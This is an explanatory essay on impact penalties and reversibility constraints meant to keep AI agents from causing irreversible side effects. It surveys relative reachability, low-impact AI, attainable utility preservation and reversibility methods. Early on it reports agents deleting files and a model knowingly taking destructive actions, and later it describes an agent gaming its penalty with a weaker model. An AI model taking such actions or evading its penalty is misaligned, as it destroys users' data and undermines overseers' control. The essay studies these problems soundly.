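# Whether an AI can do useful work without irreversibly destroying what is already valuable

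## What is the problem with penalising an AI for changing the world?

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward according to how much the agent changes the world. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task doesn't require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses two examples to show what such a penalty has to achieve. In one, a robot has to get from one point to another as fast as possible, and the shortest path runs through a vase that would break. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible. A good penalty would still prevent the robot from breaking the vase, because it can walk around it and lose only a little time, but allow the other agent to break the eggs, because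 it can't make an omelette otherwise.

A penalty on changing the world also discourages useful work, because useful work consists of changes. An AI forbidden to do anything irreversible would not break a vase, but it could not make an omelette either, since that means breaking eggs. If it were rewarded only for finishing tasks, it would make the omelette even if that meant breaking the vase. The designer therefore has to find a way to penalise damage more heavily than the changes the work requires.

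AI agents now cause this kind of damage in ordinary office work. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also deleted a year of lecture notes. In tests of its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic still found occasional "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". Its analyses of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware at the time that it was transgressing. At least in those cases, then, the model knew the action was out of bounds but lacked a sufficient reason to refrain, and a penalty is one way to supply that reason.

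### States, actions and values

The proposals share a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, which includes everything relevant, such as where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the world moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

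The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows the best policy. The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is what it can expect if it takes that action now and follows the best policy afterwards:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})], \qquad V(s_t) = \max_a Q(s_t,a).$$

Suppose the vase stands directly in front of the robot. The trip takes four steps through the vase and six steps around it. The robot gets a reward of 10 only on arrival, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Stepping into the vase is then worth $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$ and stepping aside is worth $10 \times 0.9^5 = 5.90$, so the robot breaks the vase to gain an extra 1.39.

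The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one time step, as if the agent were switched off for that step. In the example its value is 6.56, because the robot can wait once and then walk through the vase. Many impact penalties use the no-op as a baseline for what would have happened without the agent.

"Value" is a technical term here, as Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*. $V$ and $Q$ count only what the reward function counts. The robot's reward function does not include the vase, so $V$ is exactly the same whether the vase is broken or intact, even if its owner loved it.

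### Why designers wanted a penalty and not a list

The simplest remedy is to reduce the agent's reward if it breaks the vase. Amodei, Olah and colleagues considered this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the paper that put side effects on the agenda of machine learning, and asked what happens when there are many different things the agent could break. A robot moving a box across a room might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can foresee and penalise every such disruption. If the designer leaves something out, an agent that maximises its reward may wreck it for even a tiny advantage, as with the 1.39 above.

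Lists work when someone has thought of the right entry. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software agent that is ordered to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. They gave their agent two kinds of handwritten constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent to make a given condition false, and it overrides direct orders. A "restore" constraint requires the agent to put things back by the end, unless the order itself conflicts with that. If a dont-disturb constraint protects files that are not yet on tape, the planning program can either drop the deletion or archive the file first, which frees the disk space without losing the document. But this depends on somebody having written the constraint about files, and Weld and Etzioni also assume that the agent is the only cause of change and can predict every effect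 of its actions.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) observed that an AI could obey an instruction such as "filter spam" by shutting down the whole internet. A designer who adds a clause against killing people soon needs others about imprisonment, lost happiness and lost liberty, and the number of clauses grows with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed replacing them all with a single general definition of "low impact".

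The difficulty resembles an older one in logic, the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed in 1969. McCarthy's *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) described it as the problem of "avoiding having to state what doesn't change when an action occurs". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a logical program with only two facts, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. The program cannot conclude that an object painted blue is still blue after it is moved to the garden. Someone has to add that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. With $M$ actions and $N$ properties, the program needs almost $M \times N$ such statements, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties require nearly 100,000. Logicians replaced these statements with a default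 assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

An impact penalty applies that descriptive default to an agent's conduct, so the agent should leave each thing as it is unless the task gives it enough reason to change it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans explain the appeal in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* by splitting the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about the environment. Designers know their task, so they tend to get the first part roughly right. The environmental part has to cover everything else that could happen, so mistakes are more likely there, and a penalty on large changes is a coarse substitute for it.

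Logicians assume by default that most things stay the same when someone paints a chair. Using that default to govern conduct needs a new defence, because it now implies a value judgement that most things ought to stay the same. Amodei and colleagues argued that the environment is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. This is persuasive for a tidy office or a professor's hard disk, but much less so for a flooded cellar, which people want changed.

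### The general form of an impact penalty

Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the agent's action leads to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, the real or hypothetical state with which the designer compares that state. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between the two as a number, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein's earlier version, $U = u - \mu R$, has the same form, with $u$ for the task, $R$ for the impact and $\mu$ for the strength of the penalty.

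The designer can make these three choices separately. The baseline might be the world as it was at the start, or as it would be now if the agent had not intervened. The deviation measure might count the states the agent can no longer reach, as relative reachability does, or track how well the agent could still pursue various other goals, as attainable utility preservation does. Naiff and Goel add a requirement implicit in the formula, that the agent needs a model that predicts what its actions will do, because it cannot avoid an effect it does not foresee.

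The formula doesn't distinguish intended changes from unintended ones, so the agent makes a change whenever the reward it gains exceeds the penalty. In the robot example, walking through the vase gained 1.39. If a broken vase counts as 1 and the penalty applies once, at the moment of breakage, any $\beta$ above 1.39 makes the robot go around. In the cooking example, suppose the cook breaks the eggs on the first step and receives a reward of 10 for an omelette on the fourth. The omelette is worth 7.29 before the penalty, compared with 0 for doing nothing. If the broken eggs together count as 1, the cook makes the omelette for any $\beta$ below 7.29, so any $\beta$ between 1.39 and 7.29 gives the right behaviour in both cases. But if the omelette takes six eggs and each counts as 1, the upper limit falls to about 1.22, and no $\beta$ both saves the vase and permits the omelette. A poor deviation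 measure can therefore make the problem impossible to solve by tuning $\beta$.

Whether a penalty prevents damage also depends on the size of the task reward. If the reward for arrival is 100 instead of 10, taking the short cut gains the agent almost 14, and a penalty that used to protect the vase no longer does. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of damage. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore wanted the task reward to have an upper bound, which the agent could nearly reach without extraordinary effort, and the penalty to have no bound. The alternative is a hard constraint, which no reward can override. Krakovna and colleagues rejected constraints as a general solution because an agent that must always be able to return to its starting state can never break an egg to make an omelette, however large the reward.

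$\beta$ is hard to set in practice. Krakovna and colleagues, in their experiments on small grid worlds, tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of the designer's true preferences. That is a fair way to compare penalties, but a designer who had such a measure for the real world would have little need for a penalty. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, suggest loosely interpreting the penalty's strength as the designer's suspicion that the task reward is wrong. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the strength while the agent runs and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

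*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers working on language-model agents have mostly considered side effects when evaluating systems. Two other experiments from 2026 applied a penalty and measured how it affected useful work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could grant one another favours, some of which were traps that harmed an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among the traps from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success of the agents asking for them fell by as much, so part of the added safety came from helping less. The results in *RLVP* (2026) are more encouraging, since a penalty on destructive actions reduced them sixfold compared with training on outcomes alone, and the agent issued more productive commands than before. But the conditions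 were favourable, because the method requires a concrete action that a program can check and pairs the penalty with a credit for the acceptable alternative. In both experiments the designers had specified in advance what counted as damage. The results show that a penalty need not stop an agent from doing useful work, but they leave open whether a general measure of change could identify damage that no one had specified.

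### What "destroying existing value" can mean

Existing value is the worth of what exists now, as opposed to what someone could create. People who want an AI to spare it may have any of three concerns, and whether the AI can do so and still do useful work may depend on the concern.

One concern is that an AI may close off options. Turner and colleagues describe a factory robot with a faulty reward function that breaks an expensive machine. The designers can correct the reward function the same afternoon, but the machine stays broken and can no longer make products. Since nobody knows in advance what the corrected goal will be, Turner and colleagues want the agent to keep many goals within reach. This view is attractive because the designer need not know what people value, but it also means that a vase matters only for the goals and future states that depend on it.

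Another concern is that people may end up worse off. Amodei and colleagues treat side effects as a stand-in for negative externalities, the harms that one party's actions impose on others, and they note that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Weld and Etzioni had the same concern when they asked how to formalise "harm". An agent designed to avoid harming people needs some account of whose interests are at stake and what would set them back, which requires far more than counting reachable states.

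The remaining concern is the loss of particular valued things, such as a manuscript or a vase from a grandmother. Weld and Etzioni called the deleted documents "irreplaceable", and the word also fits the professor's lecture notes. The worth belongs to the thing itself, so an equally good substitute does not make up for its loss.

An AI can make people worse off, close off options or destroy something people value, and each of these can happen without the other two. A cleaning robot that runs all night makes a household miserable, but by morning it may have broken nothing and closed off no important option. A robot that smashes the grandmother's vase and replaces it with a perfect copy destroys the original but leaves every practical option open, and if nobody ever finds out, it is hard to say who is worse off. A cook who breaks eggs can no longer boil them, so some options close, but the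 person who eats them is better off and nobody treasured those eggs in particular.

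## Every action changes the world, so which changes count?

Nobody can protect what is already valuable by keeping the world exactly as it was, because every action changes it. When a robot walks around a vase, its motors warm the air, and the heat spreads through the room and does not flow back on its own. Under the second law of thermodynamics, which applies to every action, the entropy of an isolated system (a measure of how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from outside) practically never falls. An air conditioner can cool the room, but only by releasing more heat outdoors than it removes. So even though the vase is whole and the room looks the same, the world cannot be returned to its exact earlier state.

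Victoria Krakovna, the first author of the relative reachability paper, observed in a 2019 online discussion, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, that every action is irreversible, including inaction. Even when a robot is idle, it draws power and the air around it moves. Suppose a designer subtracted 1 from the value of any plan that puts the exact earlier state out of reach. The robot would lose 1 whether it broke the vase, walked around it or stood still. An equal deduction from every plan leaves their order unchanged, so the robot would break the vase just as it would without a penalty. On this strict reading, no AI can avoid irreversible loss, whether it works or stays idle. The question is only interesting if the deviation measure ignores most changes.

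Ignoring microscopic changes isn't enough, because they grow. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz built a model of three equations whose behaviour is extremely sensitive to its starting conditions (Palmer 2024, *Physics Today*). In such a system, a small difference keeps doubling until the two histories have little in common. A difference that doubled every two days would be a billion times larger after two months. In the 2019 discussion, the AI researcher Daniel Filan applied this to an AI. Heat from its computer moves air particles, which changes later weather, so people do things at different times, meet different partners and have different children. Naiff and Goel note that lifting a finger could do the same by delaying a conception for a few seconds, which is a puzzle for moral philosophy too. After a few generations, the worlds with and without the action contain different people.

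### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein tried to define low impact in spite of this. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never starts, an early form of the inaction baseline. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ that it doesn't. The AI compares what it expects given $X$ with what it expects given $\neg X$. The designers also keep the AI in a sealed box so that people outside can't see whether it is running, and so its mere existence makes little difference.

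The next step is to describe the world coarsely. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these variables have the same values, which they collect in a list $V_w$ for each world $w$. The penalty is the largest difference that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any such list:

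$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

The variables serve as tripwires, so even one that few people care about, such as the brightness of the South Pole, can be useful. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of them, so that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some. The tripwires have to work early, because an AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to its expected value. Some variables are unsuitable because they are too close to the AI. For example, its own electricity use always shows that it is on, whereas its effect on a whole county's use is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

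Suppose the only variable is the winner of a close election between Alice and Bob. If each has a 50 per cent chance with or without the AI, $R$ is 0. If the AI rigs the vote for Alice, her chance rises to 100 per cent and $R$ is 0.5. Now add a thousand coin tosses that the AI does not influence. Each list has to specify the winner and the result of every toss, so no list has a probability above $2^{-1000}$, and $R$ can't exceed that either, even though the AI still rigs the vote. Taken literally, the formula makes $R$ close to 0 for almost any catastrophe once there are enough noisy variables. A designer can repair it by comparing each variable separately or by adding up the differences over all lists, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the maximum. Naiff and Goel restate the proposal using the variables' values instead of their probabilities. Their version has the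 opposite fault, because two worlds with a thousand independent tosses almost certainly differ in at least one toss, which keeps the penalty near its maximum whatever the AI does.

### Could anyone tell that the AI had existed?

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider a test that needs no list of variables. If somebody lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they probably had very little impact. The AI could likewise aim for a future in which nobody can tell whether it ever ran.

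To measure this, they imagine an ideal reasoner who examines the world about fifty years later through a growing random sample of all the data in it. The reasoner compares two hypotheses, that the AI ran and that it didn't. The measure is the fraction of the data the reasoner needs before the sample is ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. That fraction is tiny if the AI has reorganised the planet and close to one if the AI has been cautious, so the penalty has to rise as the fraction falls.

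Judging changes by how detectable they are later requires no decision about which features matter, but detectability is a poor guide to harm. If an AI carved its name into a cliff, the change would be easy to detect for centuries, whereas if it let a solitary person die, there might be hardly any evidence fifty years later.

### Getting useful work out of a low-impact AI

Any of these measures would also restrain the AI from doing its task. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that designers can safely solve this by starting with a penalty so strong that the AI does nothing, then weakening it until the AI begins to act. They might weaken it a million times without effect, then find that the next change takes the AI straight from doing nothing to being dangerous. There may be no safe setting at all, since news that the AI had done anything could affect economic policy or the future of AI research,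 and the AI could foresee that.

Their alternative is to exempt the change that people want. Suppose an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, a choice that a random device would otherwise make. The designers tell the AI to compare only worlds in which the chosen stock turned out best. Such a world had a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising without the AI, so it is otherwise ordinary. The AI may make this lucky outcome likely, but it has to keep everything else close to such a world.

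The other example is an asteroid on course for Earth. A single low-impact AI would not help, because saving the planet is an enormous change. So the designers build two AIs, and each calculates one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser. The first is designed to optimize only for worlds in which the second is off. In those worlds the laser misses without the other coordinate, so the first AI can give the right answer without expecting any large effect. The second is designed the same way, with the roles reversed. Since both are actually on, the laser hits. This fails if the AIs can move around and discover each other.

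These devices show that a low-impact AI could produce a large benefit, but someone has to identify that benefit in advance and build an exemption for it. This is feasible for deflecting an asteroid but much harder for an assistant that runs a hundred different errands a day.

### Predictable and chaotic effects

Armstrong and Levinstein's use of probabilities solves part of the problem of chaos. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice partly because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins by one vote, so the breakfast changed the result. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count it as high impact, because many other small things could have swung such a close election. The AI had no reason beforehand to think that apricots favoured either candidate, so Alice's chance was the same with both breakfasts and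 the penalty is zero.

The philosophical paper *Causation Beyond Manipulation* examines the same combination in the butterfly effect. Whether a tornado occurs depends on whether a butterfly flaps its wings, yet the flap does not change the tornado's probability. Theories of causation differ on whether the flap counts as a cause. A designer can leave that question open and define the penalty by what the AI can predict.

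The line between the two kinds of effect moves as the AI improves. A better forecaster might foresee that apricots would put the voter in a mood for Alice, and the same breakfast would then incur a penalty. In the 2019 discussion, Krakovna worried that an agent that isn't penalized for butterfly effects might cause them on purpose. Restricting its ability to model the future would prevent this, but would obviously make it less useful. But an agent that can cause a butterfly effect on purpose can also predict it, so a penalty based on its best predictions would cover it. The danger arises when the agent plans with one model of the world and calculates its penalty with a worse one. Naiff and Goel see a strong incentive for an agent to do this, since one that comes to believe its actions are harmless can pursue its goal unhindered.

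### Why size is the wrong measure

Not every foreseeable change matters. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that realises its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably alter the orbits of the planets within a billion years. The AI can estimate by how much. Measured by mass displaced, killing every human being would be a trivial change by comparison.

If a deviation measure multiplies mass by the distance it moves, the Earth counts for far more than people do. All living people together weigh about $4 \times 10^{11}$ kilograms, and the Earth weighs about $6 \times 10^{24}$. Shifting the Earth by one metre would therefore count about as much as carrying the whole human population a hundred times as far away as the Sun. An AI with this measure might even kill everyone if that helped it reduce the total deviation.

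Coarse variables don't prevent this, because planets and orbits are already very coarse. Distinguishing chaotic effects from predictable ones doesn't prevent it either, because the AI can predict the orbits. The deaths are different because people care about them enormously and hardly care at all about a small change of orbit in a billion years. Filan raised a similar example in an interview with Krakovna on the podcast AXRP (2021). If an agent deliberately made a hurricane hit an important city, he said, that would surely be a side effect, but he asked what distinguishes it from other disturbances of the climate except that people mind it more. Krakovna replied that a useful measure independent of what people value is probably impossible, and credited the point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher.

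### Shah's argument

In a 2018 comment on Alex Turner's proposal *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Shah wrote that it is hard for one measure to be objective, safe and non-trivial at once. An objective measure does not depend on human values, a safe one prevents every catastrophic plan, and a non-trivial one still lets the AI do something useful. Shah repeated the argument in a March 2019 newsletter, replacing "non-trivialness" with "usefulness".

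Any two of objectivity, safety and usefulness are easy to combine. In Turner's proposal, the AI's utility lies between 0 and 1, so a penalty of 1.01 on everything except inaction is objective and perfectly safe, but the AI never does anything. With no penalty, the AI is useful and the measure is trivially objective, since it depends on nobody's values, but nothing prevents a catastrophe. A complete account of what people value would make the AI safe and useful, but the measure would no longer be objective.

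Shah used AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human players at the board game Go, to explain why it is difficult to have all three. If people had valued human superiority at games above almost everything else, AlphaGo's victory would have been a catastrophe. An objective measure has to give the victory the same number in that world as in ours, so it must either permit the victory in both worlds, including the one where it is a catastrophe, or forbid it in both, including ours, where the program is useful.

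Turner answered that a program could win at Go and still leave people able to switch it off and be the best players again, and that human goals seldom take the form "this must never happen, even once". The disagreement is about which values a measure must be safe for. The Go example is very hard to answer if those include any conceivable values, but a measure defined without reference to human values might still protect the ones people actually have. That remains possible because Shah offered the argument as an expectation, not a proof.

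### Does protecting abilities protect values?

Turner defines impact as change in how well agents can achieve their goals, rather than change in the positions of particles or the identity of objects. Painting some cars pink has a small impact because almost everything else remains possible, while filling the universe with pink cars has a huge one because little else can be done afterwards. Attainable utility preservation applies this idea by penalizing the AI for changes in how well it could itself pursue a set of extra goals.

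The hope is that people with very different goals need the same things. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to build a cathedral both need energy, materials and a habitable planet, so an AI that leaves these alone protects both people without knowing what either wants. Turner later emphasised power, arguing that if an AI harmed people, it would mostly do so to become more able to reach its own goal. Turner wrote that penalising this gain in power "doesn't require knowing anything about human values in particular".

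This account deals well with entropy and chaos. Krakovna pointed out in the 2019 discussion that abilities can persist even if the world never returns to an earlier state. If one of the extra goals is to have intact vases, breaking a vase makes that goal harder to reach, even if the weather and the people change in every possible future.

Turner also offered a theorem, "no free attainable utility". If an action changes how well the AI can achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes how well the AI could achieve at least one other goal. Every such action therefore incurs some penalty, provided the extra goals include every computable one. But one commenter showed that a trivial goal is enough to satisfy the theorem. For any action, there is a goal that gives 1 to histories in which the AI took that action and 0 to histories in which it did nothing. Making tea, for example,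 affects the goal of having made tea. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that harmful actions incur larger penalties than useful ones, only that every departure from inaction incurs some penalty.

This depends on the extra goals. Krakovna expected that goals chosen at random would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules, so that a penalty based on them would depend mostly on changes to the air and hardly at all on what happens to the vase. The designer can instead choose goals about vases, machines and people, but that requires some knowledge of what matters. Armstrong and Levinstein had already met this problem in a variant of their own proposal that compares the AI's effect on a large set of utility functions. They suggested choosing a set that roughly includes everything humans may really care about.

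Turner's reply therefore partly answers Shah's argument. It gives a reason to expect that a fairly general penalty would prevent disasters that ruin nearly every goal, such as turning the planet into paperclips. The penalty would protect much less against harms that leave general abilities intact. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, made this objection in 2019. Dai argued that Turner's method aims to prevent catastrophes, not side effects in general, so an AI that was safe only because of it would be unfit for ordinary jobs such as inventing a better widget. People would have to reserve the AI for work on preventing human extinction, where lesser damage is worth risking.

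### Is it easier than learning what people value?

If the measure needs some knowledge of values, a designer may wonder whether to put all of that knowledge into the AI's goal instead and drop the penalty. Filan suspected that the argument leads there, because a workable measure would need a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge outcomes, and getting that description might take as much human input as teaching the AI their values directly. Filan called this more an impression than a belief.

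Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, came to a similar conclusion in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), arguing that a measure would have to capture basically everything people might care about to make an AI's objective safe, and that it is then unclear what the measure adds. Hubinger also objected that designers normally build a penalty into the score used to train the system, which does little good if the trained system ends up with a different goal.

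Hubinger still thought the mathematics could help check whether an AI serves some goals better than others. For example, an AI's help might produce gains of 2, 2 and 2 for three goals, or gains of 6, 0 and 0. The average gain is 2 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first and about 2.8 in the second, where the AI favours one goal over the rest. That would be useful to know, but the test measures only even-handedness, so an AI could pass it by damaging every goal equally.

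Krakovna accepted that the measure has to depend on human values to some extent and proposed a more modest standard, that designing it should be easier than learning those values in full. This may be achievable, because one existing method infers preferences from the state in which the AI finds the world, without asking anybody. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been taking care not to knock it over.

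Naiff and Goel add that mistakes about impact are more forgivable. An AI that overestimates the impact of an action only loses some useful work, and the measure has to be accurate only for the mild actions that the AI is allowed to take. People also agree more about impact than about value. In Naiff and Goel's example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have recognised the invasion of Poland as a large change. Where people disagree, Naiff and Goel suggest taking the highest estimate, so an action counts as impactful if it is impactful to anyone. That is reasonable for two people in one house, but in a city of millions nearly everything an AI could do matters a great deal to somebody, so the penalty again comes close to the constant 1.01.

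## When can an action be undone?

If an AI could undo everything it did, it could try any plan without permanently destroying anything. Many designers have therefore tried to restrain an AI only when it is about to do something it can't undo. This is much easier than describing everything people value, but the approach depends on what "undo" means.

Suppose a household robot knocks a book off a shelf, breaks a window and makes its owner miss a concert. It can put the book back where it was, which is exact restoration. It can fit a new pane, which is a different piece of glass but restores what matters because it keeps out the rain as well as the old one did. It can't bring back the concert, but the owner may accept the price of the ticket and a seat at another concert as compensation.

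No action can be reversed down to the last air molecule, so an "exact" restoration always means returning a chosen list of features to their old values. Whether restoring what matters is good enough depends on why somebody valued the thing. A new window pane is fine if the owner wants to keep warm, but not if the old one was medieval stained glass. Compensation can leave the owner no worse off, but it doesn't bring back the thing itself.

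### Always being able to get home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) is about robots that learn by trial and error. Most learning methods of the time assumed that an agent could get from any state to any other, and so could eventually recover from every mistake. This is false for a model helicopter, which can't repair itself after a crash.

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent starts from a home state $s_0$ and explores by following a policy $\pi_o$, until somebody recalls it at a time $T$. It may use $\pi_o$ only if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

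$$\Pr\left(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \mid \pi_o \text{ until } T,\ \text{then } \pi_r\right) \ge \delta.$$

The probability accounts for both bad luck and the agent's ignorance of its surroundings. Moldovan and Abbeel let the designer choose the safety level $\delta$ and did not require certainty, because there is nearly always a tiny chance of an accident.

The requirement applies to whole policies because the same step can be safe in one plan and unsafe in another, a difference that a list of forbidden places can't express. Suppose a rover has a 10 per cent chance of falling into a gorge each time it crosses a bridge. If the plan has it cross once before it is recalled, it gets home with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which satisfies a safety level of 0.8. If the plan has it go back and forth until it is on the far side for the fifth time, getting home takes ten crossings in total,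 and the probability falls to $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35.

The agent also has to know the way back. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the return route goes through one place in half of the possible worlds and through another in the rest. A way back exists in every world, but an agent that can't tell which world it is in may take the wrong route.

Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, although it rules out some safe policies.

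They tested it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. An ordinary explorer got stuck this way, and reduced the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 units, compared with 7,680 for a rover with $\delta = 0.98$ and 35,975 for one with $\delta = 0.70$. With $\delta = 1$, safe exploration was impossible.

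Here, requiring the agent to be able to return made it more productive, since a stuck rover does no more work. But mapping is unusual work because it uses nothing up. The simulation also recorded only the terrain and the rover's position, so a rover that left wheel tracks across a whole plain would still have counted as home.

### Learning the way back

Moldovan and Abbeel's method needs an explicit model of how the world might behave. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) instead had the agent learn from experience how to undo its work. They mainly wanted to save labour, because a person usually has to put everything back after each attempt when a robot practises a task.

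In Leave No Trace, an agent learns a forward policy for doing the task and a reset policy for returning to the start. Before each step of the task, it estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent skips the step and goes back. When a successful reset is worth 1 and a failed one 0, the agent is estimating the probability that the reset will succeed. If the reset policy still fails after a set number of attempts, the agent treats its state as irreversible and asks for human help.

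In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without increasing the steps the agent needed to solve the task. A simulated arm that pushed a puck eventually earned the same reward as one trained in the usual way, with half the manual resets. In another grid world, the agent could finish its task at either of two goals but could return from only one. The forward policy had no preference between them, but the reset policy kept the agent away from the goal it could not return from. People want the same behaviour around the vase, where a harmless route is also available.

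In this method, a reset restores what the designers thought mattered. For a simulated cheetah running along a cliff, they wrote a score that depended mostly on whether the cheetah was standing up near its starting point. The method doesn't provide such a score for a kitchen or an office, so somebody would have to decide what the score should include.

Eysenbach and colleagues point out two other weaknesses. The agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one, so it might have to break one vase to learn not to break others. It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

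### Judging reversibility from the order of events

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) found a way to estimate reversibility without attempting a reset. They train a program to predict which of two moments from an agent's past came first. When two events always come in the same order, an irreversible step probably lies between them. For example, the program soon learns that a whole vase comes before a broken one, but it can only guess whether a door was open or closed first.

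The agent can lose some reward for a step that seems irreversible, but still take the step if the task reward is large enough. More strictly, it can avoid every step whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested their method in simulated worlds, including one where the agent spoils grass by walking on it, and in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner can never come out. If they set the threshold too high, the agent could not learn its task.

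The order of events is only indirect evidence of whether an action can be undone, and it can mislead in both directions. If nobody in the recordings ever closes the door, opening it looks irreversible. If a household replaces every broken vase with an identical one, whole vases appear after broken ones as well as before them, so breaking a vase looks reversible even if the original was a family heirloom.

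*Learning to Undo* (2025) also criticises the method for looking only a fixed distance ahead, which means it can miss a long route back, and for applying one threshold everywhere, which the designer has to retune for each new environment. The paper's proposed replacement keeps updating its estimate of reversibility from observed outcomes and adds an explicit operation for rolling back a bad step.

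### A return constraint forbids the omelette

Lowering the safety level does not answer Krakovna and colleagues' objection about the omelette. Once the eggs are broken, the chance of getting them back whole is zero, which is below a safety level of 0.1 as well as one of 0.98. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can reset from at least one of the highest-reward states. That assumption holds for pushing a puck but not for cooking.

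A strict constraint would also forbid some welcome changes. A robot that vaccinates a child can't undo the vaccination, and an agent that tells a doctor the right diagnosis can't make the doctor forget it.

The designer can let the agent make an omelette by turning the reversibility constraint into a penalty, as in relative reachability and the softer version of Grinsztajn and colleagues' method. The designer can also describe the home state more loosely, as a clean kitchen with a dozen eggs in the fridge. An agent that can buy eggs can return to that state, so it may cook. But if the description requires only that there be a vase on the table, the agent may also break the vase and order another. Somebody has to tell the agent that it can replace the eggs but not this vase, which requires the knowledge about values that a reversibility test was supposed to make unnecessary.

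### Grading the tools that agents use

Agents now act mostly by calling software tools, so reversibility can be judged one tool at a time. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts these calls into five classes and applies the classes to 536 tools available to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

| Class | What undoing the action would take | Tools with this draft label |
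|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the tool only reads | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 |

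Restoring an earlier state exactly requires three conditions. A complete record of that state must exist. Whoever the agent is acting for must already be able to restore it without anyone else's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log, which records every change, may meet only the first condition.

The last condition explains why so many tools count as irreversible. Once someone has read a message, the sender can't undo that, even by deleting the stored copy. *Small agents should know what their tools do* classifies sending an email as destructive for the same reason, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox.

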